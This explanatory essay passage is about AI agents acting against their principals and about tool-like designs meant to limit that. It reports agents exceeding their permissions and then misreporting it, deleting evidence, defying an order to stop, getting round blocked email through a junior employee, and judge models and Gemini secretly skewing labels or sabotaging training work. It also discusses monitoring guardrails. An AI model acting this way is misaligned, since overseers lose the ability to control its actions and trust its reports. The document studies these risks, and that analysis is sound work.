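When agents cheat, deceive people or exceed their permissions without being asked to, they usually do so in service of their assigned task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model UK AISI tested on hacking tasks sometimes tried to cheat by taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Models often failed to admit it afterwards. METR likewise found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it.

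Agents also sometimes act on moral views that nobody asked them to enforce. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, a company founder asked an agent to send investors a misleading notice about a payout. In some runs, GPT-5.5 helped him and deleted the record of a suspicious payment. In another run, it took the evidence to his lawyer and warned the investors, even though he had told it to stop. OpenAI's published rules call for a refusal, so both responses broke them.

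Such behaviour depends on the access that people give an agent. The agent could warn the investors only because it had access to the founder's files and messages. Removing a permission helps, but an agent with social abilities may find another way to act. In another scenario, a Claude Opus 4.5 agent believed that its company was publishing a false safety result. The company's systems blocked its email to outside auditors, so it gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her write a post for researchers at other companies. It also warned her of the risks and told her that she did not have to act, so it is hard to say exactly where support became pressure.

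### Keeping systems tool-like by design

If the worst behaviour depends on properties that people add, they could choose not to add them. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something like this in a 2012 essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver but doesn't drive the car. A "tool AI" would similarly calculate which action best served some purpose and explain its answer, whereas an agent would carry out the action. For the coffee shop, the tool would recommend a wholesaler and the owner would place the order.

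The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outperform tools. People slow a tool down because they have to approve and carry out each step. An agent can also learn faster by choosing which experiments to run, which data to collect and how to use its computing power. Competition would therefore push developers from tools to agents even if everyone knew tools were safer.

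Gwern's prediction about what developers would build has largely come true, as the spread of agents in programming and finance shows. But his argument is weaker where a few decisions carry most of the risk. If a shop's agent makes 200 decisions a day and a person spends three minutes checking each, that takes ten hours. If only the ten largest orders need approval, it takes half an hour. The owner keeps most of the speed and can still stop an expensive mistake. However, many small decisions may add up to a large one, and an agent might persuade the owner to approve a bad order.

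In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that AI could reach very high levels of ability as a collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited resources. One service might forecast the shop's sales, another compare suppliers and a third draft orders. None would need the goal of keeping the shop supplied for a year. Drexler thought that even research on better AI could work this way, so developers would not need a single general agent to make progress.

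This would remove much of the reason for self-preservation, because a service that has finished its task gains nothing by staying on. It wouldn't remove every danger from rivalry, as the narrow pricing software at German petrol stations shows. A shopkeeper could also connect the three services in a loop with a standing instruction, and the combination would behave much like an agent.

Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the 2019 debate with LeCun and Russell, proposed a more specific design with colleagues in 2025. His "Scientist AI" would have one part that develops theories to explain the evidence and another that uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Developers would train it to understand the world, not to please people or pursue goals in it. It could help with research, or act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would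 cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

The 2025 proposal was a research plan rather than a working system, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Gwern's argument applies here too, because someone could ask the system which action would best achieve a goal and connect the answer to software that carries it out. The guardrail's threshold also needs to suit the number of actions an agent takes. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, every action would pass a 1 per cent limit, but the agent would still cause ten harms a year on average.

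The experiment with AI judges is relevant to all three proposals. Those judges were tool-like systems by any ordinary standard. Each read a transcript and returned a label, with no memory or long task. Claude models still used the label to influence what would happen next. Limiting a system to answering questions is therefore not enough if its training has given it preferences about the consequences of its answers. Bengio's design is meant to avoid this problem. The same experiment could test whether it works, because a true Scientist AI should give the same label however the developer plans to use it.

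Results from Gemini 3.1 Pro give some support for using models as tools. It gave the wrong label in only 1.1 per cent of cases when it was a judge and the truthful label would discourage refusals, but it secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs when it was an agent with access to a training system. The two scenarios differ too much to prove that the role made the difference. A company could test this by giving one model the same objection to the same experiment, then letting it act in half the runs and only advise in the other half.
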